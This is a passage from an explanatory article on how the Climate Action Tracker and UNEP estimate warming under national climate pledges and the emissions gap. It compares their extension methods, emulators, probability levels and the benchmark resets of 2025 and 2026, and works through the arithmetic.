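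Once every region has a path to 2100, the analysts add the five paths together, along with emissions from international shipping and aviation and CO2 from deforestation. The deforestation baseline comes from LIMITS, a modelling project that published its results in 2013, before the Paris Agreement. The climate model needs separate figures for CO2, methane and the other gases, so the analysts estimate them from how emissions divide among gases in published scenarios. They then run these figures through MAGICC7, the current version of their emulator.

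The ranking's reliability depends on the scenarios in it, and modellers have mostly studied how the world could meet the temperature goal. Jeffery, Gütschow and colleagues, in *Measuring Success* (2018), examined the database from the IPCC's previous assessment, which the CAT used at the time. It held 192 scenarios that ended below 2°C, but only 25 with median warming of 2.5–3°C and 20 with 3–3.5°C. Most warming estimates for the pledges of the day fell between 2.5 and 3.5°C, where adding or removing a few scenarios can noticeably shift the path.

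The CAT switched to the newer database in October 2022, but its scenarios are now outdated too, according to UNEP. *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C* updates them with actual emissions since then and finds that they no longer keep warming to 1.5°C. Outdated scenarios may also distort the ranking. The lowest scenarios include steep cuts in the early 2020s that never happened. If a region started cutting as fast as possible today, its emissions could still be above those scenarios in 2035, and the CAT's method would then treat an extraordinary effort as a moderate one. That would make the projection too pessimistic, though it matters little while pledges are this weak.

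### Running the emulator

Complex climate models simulate the atmosphere and ocean on a three-dimensional grid, and a single run to 2100 can take weeks on a supercomputer. An emulator replaces the grid with a small set of equations for how much carbon the land and sea absorb, how much heat the remaining gases trap and how quickly the ocean warms. Its developers adjust the settings until it reproduces the complex models' results.

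Nobody knows exactly which settings are right, especially for how strongly temperature responds to extra CO2, so analysts run the emulator many times on the same emissions, each time with a different plausible combination of settings. Gütschow and colleagues ran it 600 times per scenario, which produced 600 temperatures for 2100. From these, analysts can calculate the median or the chance of exceeding any given level.

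UNEP's projections have used a different emulator, FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response). Its users tune it to the IPCC's climate assessments and periodically recalibrate it, so projected warming can change even if the emissions do not. Both emulators are based on much the same climate science, so the choice between them probably matters less than the assumption about how emissions continue after 2035.

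### UNEP's method

UNEP's 2016 and 2017 reports used a simpler extension, which Joeri Rogelj, Michel den Elzen and colleagues had published in 2016. As Jeffery and colleagues describe it, the researchers took scenarios from the IPCC's database in which climate policy had followed a steady course since 2010. They plotted each scenario's global emissions in 2030 against its median warming in 2100 and fitted a smooth curve to the points. They then used the curve to find the warming that matched the 2030 emissions expected under the pledges. Emissions of 52–58 GtCO2e corresponded to median warming of 2.6–3.1°C.

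This method needs only the global emissions total, so it is quick and easy to check. But it gives the same temperature whether the emissions come from a fast-growing region with few climate policies or from one that is already making deep cuts. The CAT's regional ranking keeps this difference between regions.

By 2023 UNEP had a more elaborate method, according to *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges after the first Global Stocktake* (2023). For countries without a long-term target, UNEP assumed that climate efforts would continue at a similar level of ambition, based on carbon prices from five integrated assessment models. In such models, a carbon price represents climate policy in general. For example, if a country needs the equivalent of $40 a tonne to meet its 2030 target, modellers can apply a comparable price in later decades and calculate the resulting emissions.

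Both trackers assume continued effort, but the CAT measures effort by rank and UNEP by carbon price. Their estimates could diverge if clean technology became much cheaper. A model with up-to-date costs would show larger emissions cuts at the same carbon price, but the CAT's path would reflect the change only if the scenarios in its database already included it. However, the CAT can update its estimate soon after a government announces a new target, while running several economic models takes much longer.

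### One distribution, two headline figures

If the 600 emulator runs are sorted from coolest to warmest, the median temperature lies between the 300th and 301st runs, and the world has an even chance of ending up warmer than that. Warming has about a 66% chance of staying below the temperature of roughly the 400th run. The CAT reports the median as its headline figure, while UNEP reports the 66% level.

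Gütschow and colleagues estimated that the first round of pledges would lead to median warming of 2.8°C, with a 67% chance of staying below 3.1°C. One newspaper could report that the pledges lead to 2.8°C and another that they keep warming below 3.1°C, and both would be describing the same result. In autumn 2026, the CAT's figure for current policies was a median of 2.7°C, while UNEP's was 2.8°C. Rogelj (2026), a contributor to the UNEP report, correctly described 2.8°C as the level that warming would be "kept below". The two figures look almost the same, but a median from UNEP's distribution would be lower than 2.8°C.

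A reader cannot convert one kind of figure into the other by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap grows with warming. Gütschow and colleagues fitted a straight line to each, with C as total emissions from 2011 to 2100 in thousands of GtCO2e:

median warming in 2100 = 0.80 + 0.47 × C

67% level in 2100 = 0.90 + 0.51 × C

The two lines are about 0.2°C apart if the world emits 2,000 GtCO2e over the period, and about 0.3°C apart if it emits 5,000 GtCO2e. The slope of the median line is close to the IPCC's 0.45°C, but these lines cover all greenhouse gases, and the straight-line fit holds only for the method the researchers used to split the total into individual gases.

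The same distribution can give the odds of staying below a chosen temperature. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported from UNEP's 2025 results that there would be a 21% chance of staying below 1.5°C if governments met their pledges and net-zero targets. Odds like these help anyone concerned with a particular limit see how likely the world is to exceed it.

Mixing 66% levels with medians can cause confusion even within one scenario. In UNEP's lowest-overshoot path, warming appears to fall by 0.2–0.3°C between the peak and 2100, but by the linear rule the 320 GtCO2 of removals it requires would cool the world by only about 0.14°C. Part of the discrepancy arises because the peak is a 66% level and the 2100 figure is close to a median. The median peak is lower, so the real drop is smaller than it looks. Falling methane emissions may explain some of the rest.

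### How far the extension drives the result

Gütschow and colleagues tested how much the choice of extension method matters. For each of the five regions, they drew 31 straight paths from actual emissions in 2014 to different levels in 2030, covering nearly the whole range in the IPCC's database. They extended every path to 2100 with five methods and combined the regional paths in all possible ways. They also applied the methods to real pledges, and the table gives their results for the CAT's higher estimate of the first NDCs, which put global emissions at 56.4 GtCO2e in 2030.

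| What happens after 2030 | Median warming in 2100 | Level that warming stays below with 67% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions keep their rank among scenarios (constant quantile) | 2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| Emissions follow the most similar scenarios | 2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| Emissions stay constant | 3.0°C | 3.4°C |
| The recent growth rate continues but fades to zero by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.8°C |
| Emissions change as in RCP2.6, a scenario with very strong cuts | 2.0°C | 2.2°C |
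| Emissions change as in RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions | 4.1°C | 4.6°C |

Median warming ranges from 2.0°C to 4.1°C, even though every row uses the same pledges. The highest and lowest figures come from attaching a ready-made scenario after the pledges end, which largely determines the result. The CAT also used a ready-made scenario before 2014. The other four methods give 2.5–3.4°C, which is still a wide enough range to change how a reader would judge the pledges.

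The researchers also checked whether each method separated good pledges from bad ones. They varied global emissions in 2030 from 28 Gt, about half of today's level, to 80 Gt. With constant emissions after 2030, the median warming estimate moved only from 2.1°C to 4.0°C, so even cutting emissions by about half would have appeared to miss 2°C. With RCP2.6, the median never rose above 2.4°C, even at 80 Gt. The constant quantile method gave a range of 1.3–5.1°C.

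When a tracker follows the most similar scenarios, as the CAT did in 2014, a stronger pledge can lead to a warmer projection, because some scenarios with low emissions in 2030 have high emissions later. That result would be hard to explain to a government. The constant quantile method avoids this problem because an emissions path that ranks lower among the scenarios in 2030 also ranks lower in every later year.

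The researchers evaluated a method they had developed themselves, mainly by comparing its results with the database from which it takes its numbers, so the method's design partly ensured a good match. Their case against constant emissions is stronger because it rests on simple arithmetic, in which even 28 Gt a year adds almost 2,000 Gt over 70 years. They also acknowledged a weakness in their method. Before ranking scenarios, analysts adjust them to agree with historical emissions in a chosen year, and changing that year moved the estimate by up to 0.3°C. The researchers advise trackers to keep the year fixed, since otherwise a technical update could be mistaken for a change in ambition.

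Jeffery and colleagues found that 60 of 492 scenarios in the IPCC's older database had emissions of 52–58 Gt in 2030, about the level of the pledges. Across those 60, median warming in 2100 ranged from 1.74°C to 3.55°C. The cooler scenarios generally relied on stronger policies after 2030, a full choice of technologies, large-scale carbon storage or a period above the temperature limit. At least in these models, the world could pledge that level of emissions and either meet the Paris goal or clearly miss it, depending on what happened after 2030.

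More detailed modelling did not narrow the range much. In the same review, median estimates from studies that put the pledges directly into economic models still ran from 2.7°C to 3.5°C. Unlike a ranking of scenarios, these models can show what would have to change in the energy system to get from the upper figure to the lower one. But each team still had to assume what governments would do after 2030. Some teams kept the carbon price constant, some assumed carbon intensity would keep falling at the same rate, and others assumed no new policies.

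The choice can also determine whether the pledges appear to be worth anything. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy, assumed in 2015 that emissions would drift back towards business as usual after 2030. On that assumption the pledges do little for the climate, and no 2030 target, however strict, can be compatible with 2°C. Jeffery and colleagues reply that Lomborg is criticizing how short the pledge period is, which does not help anyone judge the targets. Their reply is convincing as far as it goes, but effort can weaken, since a future government can repeal its predecessor's policies. Trackers assume continued effort as a convention, not as a forecast.

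The 2023 framework study instead assumed that countries without a long-term target would not cut emissions below their 2030 level. It used this rule because readers could easily follow it and because it avoided guessing at those countries' future policies. However, the rule gives a country no credit for the momentum its current efforts may create.

### Policy, extension and climate response

UNEP's 66% probability covers only the climate's response to the projected emissions. It doesn't account for the chance that emissions will follow a different path, so warming in 2100 is more uncertain than the figure implies.

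Policy uncertainty concerns both what the pledges mean and whether governments will keep them. With the constant quantile method, Gütschow and colleagues obtained 2.4–2.8°C from the CAT's estimates of the first NDCs and 2.4–3.2°C from another group's estimates of the same pledges. They obtained 2.9–3.2°C if countries continued on their current course. Keeping the pledges would therefore have lowered warming by around half a degree, and disagreement over what they meant could change the estimate by almost as much.

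The extension adds roughly 0.9°C of spread between the lowest and highest results, even without the two ready-made scenarios. To isolate the climate's response, analysts can fix emissions through 2100 and vary only the emulator's settings. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* does this with 841 versions of FaIR, for a new set of scenarios that climate modellers will use in the coming years. In one scenario, where CO2 emissions decline to net zero by 2100, median warming is 2.3°C, but the 5th–95th percentile range is 1.7–3.3°C.

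These ranges are not strictly comparable, because the climate range has probabilities attached, while the extension range reflects only the methods that one group of researchers tested. Still, they suggest that the climate's response and the decades after the pledges matter at least as much for the temperature in 2100 as how the pledges are interpreted. A single headline number leaves out most of this uncertainty, but the CAT also publishes a range with its median. Its *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) gives 2.2–3.4°C for current policies.

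Governments could reduce some of the uncertainty by setting clear targets for 2040 and 2050 and passing laws to meet them, which would leave trackers with fewer years of emissions to estimate. They can do less about the uncertainty in how the climate will respond, which scientists will learn more about as they observe further warming.

The difference between the temperature estimates for two sets of pledges is usually more reliable than either estimate alone. If a tracker uses the same scenarios, extension and emulator for both, many of the errors affect both estimates in the same direction. A 0.1°C drop can then reflect stronger pledges, even though each estimate could easily be wrong by half a degree. If the tracker changed any of these between estimates, the drop may have nothing to do with the pledges.

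## The benchmark pathway and the emissions gap

Warming projections for 2100 depend heavily on what trackers assume about the decades after the pledges end. The emissions gap is less exposed to that problem, because trackers measure it in a single year for which many governments have set targets. It is a subtraction:

emissions gap in 2035 = emissions if countries meet their pledges − emissions on the benchmark pathway

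The emissions gap depends as much on the benchmark as on the pledges. If emissions under the pledges would total 50 GtCO2e and the benchmark allows 25 Gt, the gap is 25 Gt. It shrinks to 20 Gt if governments promise to cut another 5 Gt or if analysts switch to a benchmark that allows 5 Gt more. A reader who sees only the gap can't tell which happened.

In October 2026 UNEP compared the same pledges with three benchmarks. The table gives the results from UNEP's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair reprinted, and Rogelj's peak temperature for the old benchmark. UNEP calculated all three gaps assuming that countries fully meet their conditional pledges.

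| Benchmark pathway | Strong cuts begin | Peak warming | Gap in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot (the old benchmark) | 2020 | 1.6°C | 25 GtCO2e |
| Lowest 1.5°C overshoot (the new benchmark) | 2025 | 1.7–1.8°C | 16 GtCO2e |
| Below 2°C (updated) | 2025 | 1.9°C | 6 GtCO2e |

The largest gap is about four times the smallest.

### How analysts choose a benchmark

Analysts start with scenarios from integrated assessment models, discard those that fail certain conditions, and take a middle value from the rest. The treaty does not specify most of these conditions, so the analysts choose them.

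A benchmark pathway is defined by a temperature limit and the probability of staying within it. For its June 2026 estimate, PBL compared the pledges with pathways that have more than a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and pathways that have more than a 67% chance of staying below 2°C. For the same limit, a higher probability requires deeper emissions cuts, which lowers the benchmark and widens the gap.

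Analysts also decide how much overshoot to allow, because pathways that end the century at 1.5°C can peak at very different temperatures. UNEP's two current benchmarks peak within 0.2°C of each other, but their 2035 emissions differ by 10 Gt. Much of that difference comes from the cuts needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100, which the below-2°C pathway doesn't require.

Every scenario also has a year in which the modelled governments begin to act strongly, which was 2020 in UNEP's old benchmark. Actual emissions instead grew by an average of 0.8% a year over the past decade, and each year of growth made the modelled path harder to return to.

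The last set of conditions limits what modellers may assume about technology and land. Without a limit on carbon removal, a model can make up for almost any delay by assuming more CO2 removal after 2050, so modellers could make the 2035 gap as small as they liked. UNEP therefore applied what it calls guardrails. According to Rogelj, the feasibility guardrails keep the near-term growth of wind, solar, hydro, nuclear and underground CO2 storage in line with current trends and planned projects. The sustainability guardrails concern CO2 storage, demand for bioenergy, biodiversity and food security.

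Tight limits on storage and bioenergy tend to widen the gap, because they leave less room for removal later and emissions have to fall sooner, whereas tight limits on how fast clean energy can grow tend to narrow it by ruling out the steepest early cuts, which raises the benchmark. UNEP may have been too cautious about clean energy. It acknowledges in its summary that solar and wind deployment has continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. If that continues, the lowest achievable path is lower than UNEP's benchmark, and the true gap is larger than 16 Gt.

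### UNEP's new benchmark

UNEP's 2025 report put the 2035 emissions gap at 23 GtCO2e for 1.5°C and 12 GtCO2e for 2°C, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). UNEP still considered it technically possible to stay below 1.5°C, though it called the odds slim. Doing so would have required emissions to fall by about 55% from 2019 levels by 2035.

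The 2025 edition already included an alternative pathway, which IIASA describes as a scenario in which rapid cuts began in 2025, with a 66% chance of limiting the overshoot to 0.3°C. A year later, UNEP dropped its old benchmark and made a pathway of this kind the main one.

The gap would have grown from 23 to 25 Gt against the old benchmark, but it is 16 Gt against the new one. Rogelj wrote that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because it shrank only when the benchmark got worse. The gap to 2°C also shrank, from 12 to 6 Gt, and the same caution applies because UNEP moved the start of strong cuts in that scenario to 2025 as well.

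The required percentage cut can mislead in the same way. It fell from 55% to 45%, but the old figure is measured from 2019 and UNEP measures the new one from 2025, when emissions were higher. The old benchmark allowed about 25 Gt in 2035. To reach that level from 58.4 Gt, the world would now have to cut emissions by 57% in ten years, or about 8% every year.

The change made even more difference for 2030. The old benchmark required emissions that year to be 43% below 2019, or roughly 32 Gt if 2019 emissions were 55.6 Gt, as the UN secretariat's data imply. The new benchmark requires them to be 18% below 2025, or about 48 Gt. The level allowed in 2030 therefore rose by some 16 Gt, about twice the rise for 2035. But emissions now have to fall faster. UNEP calculates an average cut of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 to 2030 on the old pathway.

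Because the new pathway falls slowly at first and then steeply, the gap depends strongly on the year. Governments' pledges, including conditional ones, would cut emissions by 8% by 2030, ten percentage points less than required, leaving a gap of about 6 Gt. By 2035 they would be 30 points short and the gap about three times as large, so a government that mentions only 2030 can make the world's pledges look nearly adequate.

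Like UNEP, other researchers have given up the old pathways. In April 2026 a group of scientists led by Detlef van Vuuren published the seven scenarios that climate modellers will use in the coming years. The lowest is higher than its predecessor, according to PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios*. *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from the European research network JPI Climate, also describes pathways with no or minimal overshoot as no longer attainable. It puts the lowest peak at around 1.7°C with a 50% likelihood. This is consistent with UNEP's 1.7–1.8°C at 66%, because warming is more likely to stay below a higher temperature. These conclusions come from the same small community of modellers, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the basic reason for them is that the early emissions cuts in the old pathways never happened, which anyone can check without a model.

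### Working the subtraction

UNEP's percentages allow a rough check of its gap. A 45% cut from the 2025 total of 58.4 GtCO2e would leave 32.1 Gt, and the 15% cut that countries have pledged would leave 49.6 Gt:

49.6 − 32.1 = 17.5 GtCO2e

UNEP's published figure is 16 Gt. Rounding explains some of the difference. If the required cut were 44.5% and the pledged cut 15.5% before rounding, the gap would be 16.9 Gt, which is still higher than UNEP's figure.

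The 2°C benchmark requires a 24% cut, so the same calculation gives a gap of 5.3 Gt, which is lower than the 6 Gt UNEP published. For the other benchmark, the calculation gives a gap that is too high. An error in the pledge total would have moved both results in the same direction, so at least part of the mismatch must come from the benchmarks.

The most likely explanation is that UNEP's analysts take the median of the percentage cuts and the median of the 2035 emissions levels separately. Suppose that three pathways meet the conditions, and that their models start from slightly different emissions in 2025. Emissions fall from 56 Gt to 28 Gt by 2035 in the first pathway, a cut of 50%; from 58 Gt to 34 Gt in the second, a cut of 41%; and from 64 Gt to 35 Gt in the third, a cut of 45%. The median cut is 45%, from the third pathway, but the median level is 34 Gt, from the second. Cutting 58.4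 Gt by 45% gives 32.1 Gt, almost 2 Gt below the median level. With 34 Gt as the benchmark, the gap would be 15.6 Gt, which rounds to UNEP's 16 Gt.

The published gap of 16 Gt is the better figure for comparing pledges with the benchmark in tonnes. The difference of 1.5 Gt is small compared with the differences among the pathways. The 45% cut is a central value, and UNEP gives a range of 30–60%. A 30% cut would allow 40.9 Gt in 2035 and leave a gap of about 9 Gt, while a 60% cut would allow 23.4 Gt and leave a gap of about 26 Gt. Even the old gap of 25 Gt falls between those two gaps.

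UNEP's figure of 16 also uses the more generous reading of the pledges. The low end of its estimate is a cut of 11%, which presumably excludes the conditional pledges. A cut of that size would leave emissions 2.3 Gt higher and widen the gap by the same amount.

### The Climate Action Tracker's new benchmark

The Climate Action Tracker made a similar change three weeks after UNEP. In 2025 it had found a gap of 29 GtCO2e between countries' targets and its 1.5°C pathway in 2030, growing to 31 Gt in 2035. In November 2026 it put the 2035 gap at 17–24 Gt, or 24–29 Gt under current policies alone (*Emissions Gaps*, 2026).

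The CAT's gap thus shrank by 7–14 Gt in a year, while its estimate of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C. If governments had closed a quarter or more of the gap, that estimate should have fallen, so the new benchmark must account for nearly all of the change.

The CAT used to call its benchmark pathways "Paris-compatible" and calls the new ones "Paris-aligned". The new pathways permit more warming, which few readers would guess from the names. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* (2026) compares the two and attributes the difference to five years of delay. Under the new pathways, peak warming is at least 0.1°C higher, the overshoot lasts about a decade longer, and cumulative exposure to warming above 1.5°C is roughly three times as great.

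Its conditions are stricter than UNEP's. A pathway must have more than a 66% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C in 2100, where UNEP accepts around 50%. It must also bring all greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2100, in line with Article 4 of the treaty. Several of the lowest scenarios in the new set fail one of these tests, some by as little as 0.02°C, and only five remain. The team fairly describes the near misses as very close to Paris-aligned. With so few scenarios, a small change in the thresholds can substantially change which ones are included.

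For its headline gap, the CAT uses only one of the five scenarios, Highest Possible Ambition, which allows about 29 Gt in 2035. UNEP's benchmark allows roughly 32–34 Gt. The two trackers' pledge totals overlap, so the difference in benchmarks probably explains most of the difference between UNEP's 16 Gt and the middle of the CAT's range. The CAT therefore measures governments against a scenario that one of its own parent organizations, Climate Analytics, developed with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, a former partner. A government would find it harder to dismiss a benchmark from several unconnected groups, though this connection doesn't make the CAT's benchmark wrong.

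The Climate Action Tracker calculates that following the benchmark pathway would require emissions to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050.

### Does a new benchmark forgive delay?

Critics can object that resetting a tracker's benchmark after each failure rewards the governments that failed. These governments emitted too much for years, yet the official-looking measure of their shortfall fell from 25 to 16 Gt. The current benchmark is a weak deadline if everyone expects another reset in 2030.

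Defenders of the change can answer that an unreachable benchmark is no use as a guide. Health Policy Watch reports, from a separate UNEP study of overshoot published in September 2026, that the world would have to bring CO2 emissions to zero by 2031 to stay within the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Energy ministers cannot plan for that, but they can, at least in principle, plan for a 45% cut by 2035 and use it to decide whether a new gas plant makes sense.

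The objection is weakest where it supposes that governments delay on purpose to get an easier benchmark. A finance minister is unlikely to postpone a carbon tax so that UNEP will publish a smaller gap ten years later. The reset also doesn't make the remaining work easier, since the required yearly cuts are steeper than before, and the new path relies on removing about eight years' worth of current CO2 emissions from the air this century. Delay has increased the total burden, and much of it will fall on people who are now children, even though the governments that delayed get a smaller published gap today.

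The more serious risk is that people will misread the reset. UNEP still treats 1.5°C as the goal, and in its September study it called the limit the "central benchmark for climate ambition", according to Argus Media. Yet on the day the October report came out, the UN's information centre for Western Europe published UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a page with a full heading that described the 1.5°C goal as "no longer viable". The page treated a higher benchmark as an abandoned goal, and a government looking for an excuse could easily do the same.

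Climate Analytics had raised a related concern about the September study in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). The organization's chief executive, Bill Hare, credited UNEP with describing the problem well but accused it of failing to show a way out. Climate Analytics complained that the study mentioned a fossil fuel phase-out only once, in passing, and did not remind governments of commitments they had already made. It also objected that UNEP had sidelined analyses in which governments act with the highest possible ambition and bring warming back well below 1.5°C by 2100.

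That last complaint is partly about Climate Analytics' own work, since it developed the Highest Possible Ambition scenario. Climate Analytics made the case again in November in *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*. UNEP's caution has some basis, because nobody knows whether carbon removal will work on the necessary scale. But the broader criticism is sound, because a study that explains at length why the world will miss 1.5°C and says little about fossil fuels gives readers more reason to adapt than to cut emissions. The October report met some of this criticism by setting out the required cuts for 2030, 2035 and 2040, along with benchmarks for renewables and the phase-out of fossil fuels.

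Critics and defenders want the benchmark for different purposes. A government deciding what to do next needs a pathway that starts from today's emissions, while the public needs a fixed one to judge how governments have done, because a pathway that is reset no longer shows missed targets. Trackers can publish both, as UNEP did in 2026 when it drew the old pathway as a hatched band on its main chart and gave the 25 Gt figure beside the 16 Gt one. The headline still uses the 16 Gt figure, and UNEP would have to keep the old band in later editions for readers to see how the shortfall has grown.

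The treaty also limits how often trackers can reset the benchmark. If every five years of current emissions add around 0.1°C, the lowest achievable peak would reach 1.9°C within five to ten years, the same level at which UNEP's below-2°C pathway peaks now. After another reset or two, analysts could no longer plausibly describe the benchmark as "well below" 2°C.

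## Why the trackers' warming figures differ and change from year to year

The CAT and UNEP publish new warming projections each autumn, and news reports compare them with the previous year's. The differences are usually 0.1 or 0.2°C. A government can cause a change of that size by adopting or dropping a target, and analysts can cause one by correcting old emissions data or changing how they extend a country's emissions to 2100.

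### The projections for 2025 and 2026

For 2026, the table uses the Climate Action Tracker's November update and the figures from UNEP's October report that IIASA published. The 2025 figures come from the Climate Action Tracker's press release *little change in warming outlook now for four years* and from UNEP (2025).

| Scenario | CAT, 2025 | CAT, 2026 (range) | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
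| Current policies | 2.6°C | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4) | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2) | 2.5°C unconditional, 2.3°C with conditional | 2.6°C |
| With submitted and binding long-term targets | 2.2°C | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6) | – | – |
| With all net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4) | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

The CAT's ranges overlap a good deal. Even if governments kept every promise, warming could reach 2.4°C, which is above the low end of the range for current policies. Warming could also exceed UNEP's figures. Jendrischik (2026) reports in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that UNEP estimates a 10% chance that current policies would lead to more than 3.4°C by 2100, with further warming after that.

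The scenarios also match less closely than the rows suggest. UNEP has no scenario limited to submitted and binding long-term targets. Its most optimistic scenario assumes that countries meet their conditional pledges and all their net-zero targets, so its closest counterpart is the CAT's optimistic scenario. The results available from both trackers in 2026 included a figure of 2.1°C, but the CAT's figure leaves out targets that UNEP's includes, so the matching numbers do not show that the trackers agreed.

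The figures can also differ because the CAT gives warming in 2100, while UNEP's 2025 chart, as Carbon Brief reproduced it, shows the peak during the century. On current policies the two measures are the same, because temperatures are still rising in 2100. If countries reach net zero, however, warming may peak earlier and then fall slightly, so the peak would be slightly higher than warming in 2100.

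### Putting both trackers on the same probability

The CAT's medians and UNEP's 66% levels are not directly comparable, but the two straight lines that Gütschow and colleagues fitted to their results allow a rough conversion. For UNEP's 2.8°C on current policies, it works like this:

total emissions to 2100 = (2.8 − 0.90) ÷ 0.51 = 3.73 thousand GtCO2e

median warming = 0.80 + 0.47 × 3.73 = 2.55°C

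The same steps turn UNEP's 2.6°C for pledges into about 2.4°C and its 2.1°C with net-zero targets into about 1.9°C. Gütschow and colleagues used a different emulator and older climate science, so each result could be off by about 0.1°C.

UNEP's published warming figure for current policies is higher than the CAT's, but its median is probably 0.1–0.2°C lower. For the 2030 and 2035 targets, both trackers published 2.6°C in 2026, although their medians differ by about 0.2°C. With all net-zero targets included, the published figures differ by 0.2°C, but the medians are nearly equal.

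Some of the remaining difference probably arises because the trackers project emissions beyond 2035 in different ways. The CAT's rule for weak targets lowers its estimate, so that rule can't explain why the CAT's pledge figure is higher.

### UNEP's two figures for current policies

In autumn 2026, UNEP published two different projections of warming under current policies within seven weeks. Its overshoot study, released on 2 September, gave 2.6°C by 2100, according to PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit*. Its October report gave 2.8°C. Anyone who took both figures at face value would have concluded that the outlook had worsened sharply between the two reports.

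Older data alone cannot explain the difference. Climate Analytics pointed out that UNEP had originally scheduled the September study for June, so the team may well have used projections from 2025. But UNEP's 2025 figure for current policies was also 2.8°C.

More likely, the 2.6°C figure is a median. The conversion gives almost exactly that median for a 66% level of 2.8°C, and UNEP's 2025 chart shows 50%, 66% and 90% levels for every scenario, the 50% level being the median. The September figure could also have come from the CAT, whose median for current policies was 2.6°C in 2025. Either way, the two UNEP figures would represent nearly the same projection, and UNEP could have avoided the confusion by printing the probability next to each.

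### The 2025 changes

UNEP's 2025 report appeared to bring good news. Projected warming under the pledges fell by 0.3°C, from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, and the figure for current policies fell by the same amount, from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. UNEP attributed about 0.2°C of the fall to new NDCs and updated policy projections and 0.1°C to changes in method. It also warned that the coming US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C:

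0.3 (published fall) − 0.1 (method) − 0.1 (US withdrawal) = 0.1°C

So only a third of the published improvement in the pledge figure was likely to last. Inger Andersen wrote that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

In that report, UNEP counted the US target for 2035, because the withdrawal would not take effect until January 2026, but left out the US net-zero target. In the current-policies scenario, it assumed the US government would carry out every policy rollback it had announced by September 2025, although for other countries it used policies adopted by November 2024. Each choice is defensible, but the pledge figure included a target that the US government had already stopped pursuing and was about to abandon formally.

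The CAT removed all US targets in its 2025 update, a year before UNEP did. This contributed to a rise from 2.1°C to 2.2°C in its scenario with binding long-term targets. The team later estimated the effect of the US exit at 0.06–0.07°C. Because the trackers round to one decimal place, a change that small can appear as 0.1°C or not at all. For example, an increase of 0.06°C from 2.14°C to 2.20°C would raise the published figure from 2.1°C to 2.2°C, while the same increase from 1.86°C to 1.92°C would leave it at 1.9°C.

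The CAT's figure for current policies fell from 2.7°C to 2.6°C in 2025, mostly because the team changed how it extends China's emissions to 2100. The team said that substantial new policies were not the main reason. China emits so much that a choice about how to project its emissions in the 2070s can change the figure more than a year of new laws in dozens of smaller countries.

### The 2026 changes

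According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), UNEP's projection of warming under the pledges was about 0.1°C higher than the year before. UNEP attributed the increase to the formal US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions.

A simple calculation shows that these two causes are about large enough to explain the change. UNEP had estimated that dropping the US pledge would add 2 GtCO2e to the emissions gap in 2030. If that difference lasted until 2100, it would total 140 Gt, or about 0.06°C by the rule for CO2. The data revision was smaller. UNEP's 2025 report put 2024 emissions at 57.7 Gt, but the 2026 report implies about 58.5 Gt. An extra 0.8 Gt a year until 2100 would add 60 Gt and about 0.03°C, bringing the total for both causes to 0.09°C.

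UNEP had already announced the larger part of this increase in 2025, when it said that the US withdrawal would cancel 0.1°C of that year's progress. Governments had not collectively weakened their climate plans in the meantime, but their new NDCs made a negligible difference to the outlook, according to IIASA.

The increase to 2.6°C is 0.1°C if compared with the 2025 figure for unconditional pledges, or 0.3°C if compared with the one that includes conditional pledges. IIASA describes 2.6°C as the result if countries deliver all their NDCs, which seems to include the conditional parts. But the US exit and the data revision are too small to explain a rise of 0.3°C, so an increase of 0.1°C is more plausible.

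The warming estimate in UNEP's most optimistic scenario rose from 1.9°C to 2.1°C, about twice the increase expected from the same two causes. Rounding may explain some of the remaining increase, but US net-zero policy cannot explain any of it because UNEP had already excluded the US net-zero target in 2025.

Data revisions can be much larger than the real changes in emissions that make news. US emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand rose and coal power recovered. The upward revision for 2024 was about six times as large as that increase.

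The CAT's figure for current policies went back up to 2.7°C in 2026. In a footnote to its update, the CAT attributes the rise mostly to updated historical data and refined policy projections, which narrowed the range of possible emissions, and not to major policy developments. Narrowing a range can shift its midpoint. For example, if analysts expect emissions of 50–60 Gt in some future year, the midpoint is 55 Gt. If better data rule out anything below 53 Gt, the midpoint rises to 56.5 Gt without any change in policy.

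The CAT's current-policies figure fell by 0.1°C in one year and rose by 0.1°C in the next, both times mainly for technical reasons. The team's conclusion that climate action has essentially stalled for five years fits the evidence better than reading either change as a shift in policy. If the trackers recalculated the previous year's figure with each new method and printed it beside the new one, readers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of policy without looking for a footnote.

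### How much the trackers' agreement proves

Both trackers estimate that the US withdrawal adds around 0.1°C of warming. Anne Olhoff, a lead author of UNEP's report, gave that figure in October 2026. The CAT noted that its own result was in line with UNEP's, and its footnote attributes this to UNEP's use of data from the CAT's 2025 update. The two figures are therefore essentially the same estimate. If the CAT had misjudged how much the United States would emit without its targets, UNEP would probably have repeated the mistake, and the agreement would have made the wrong figure look more reliable.

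The calculation with 2 Gt a year uses neither tracker's model, so it gives some reassurance about how the trackers convert emissions into warming. It doesn't test whether 2 Gt is the right amount, which would require estimating US emissions with and without the pledge from separate data.

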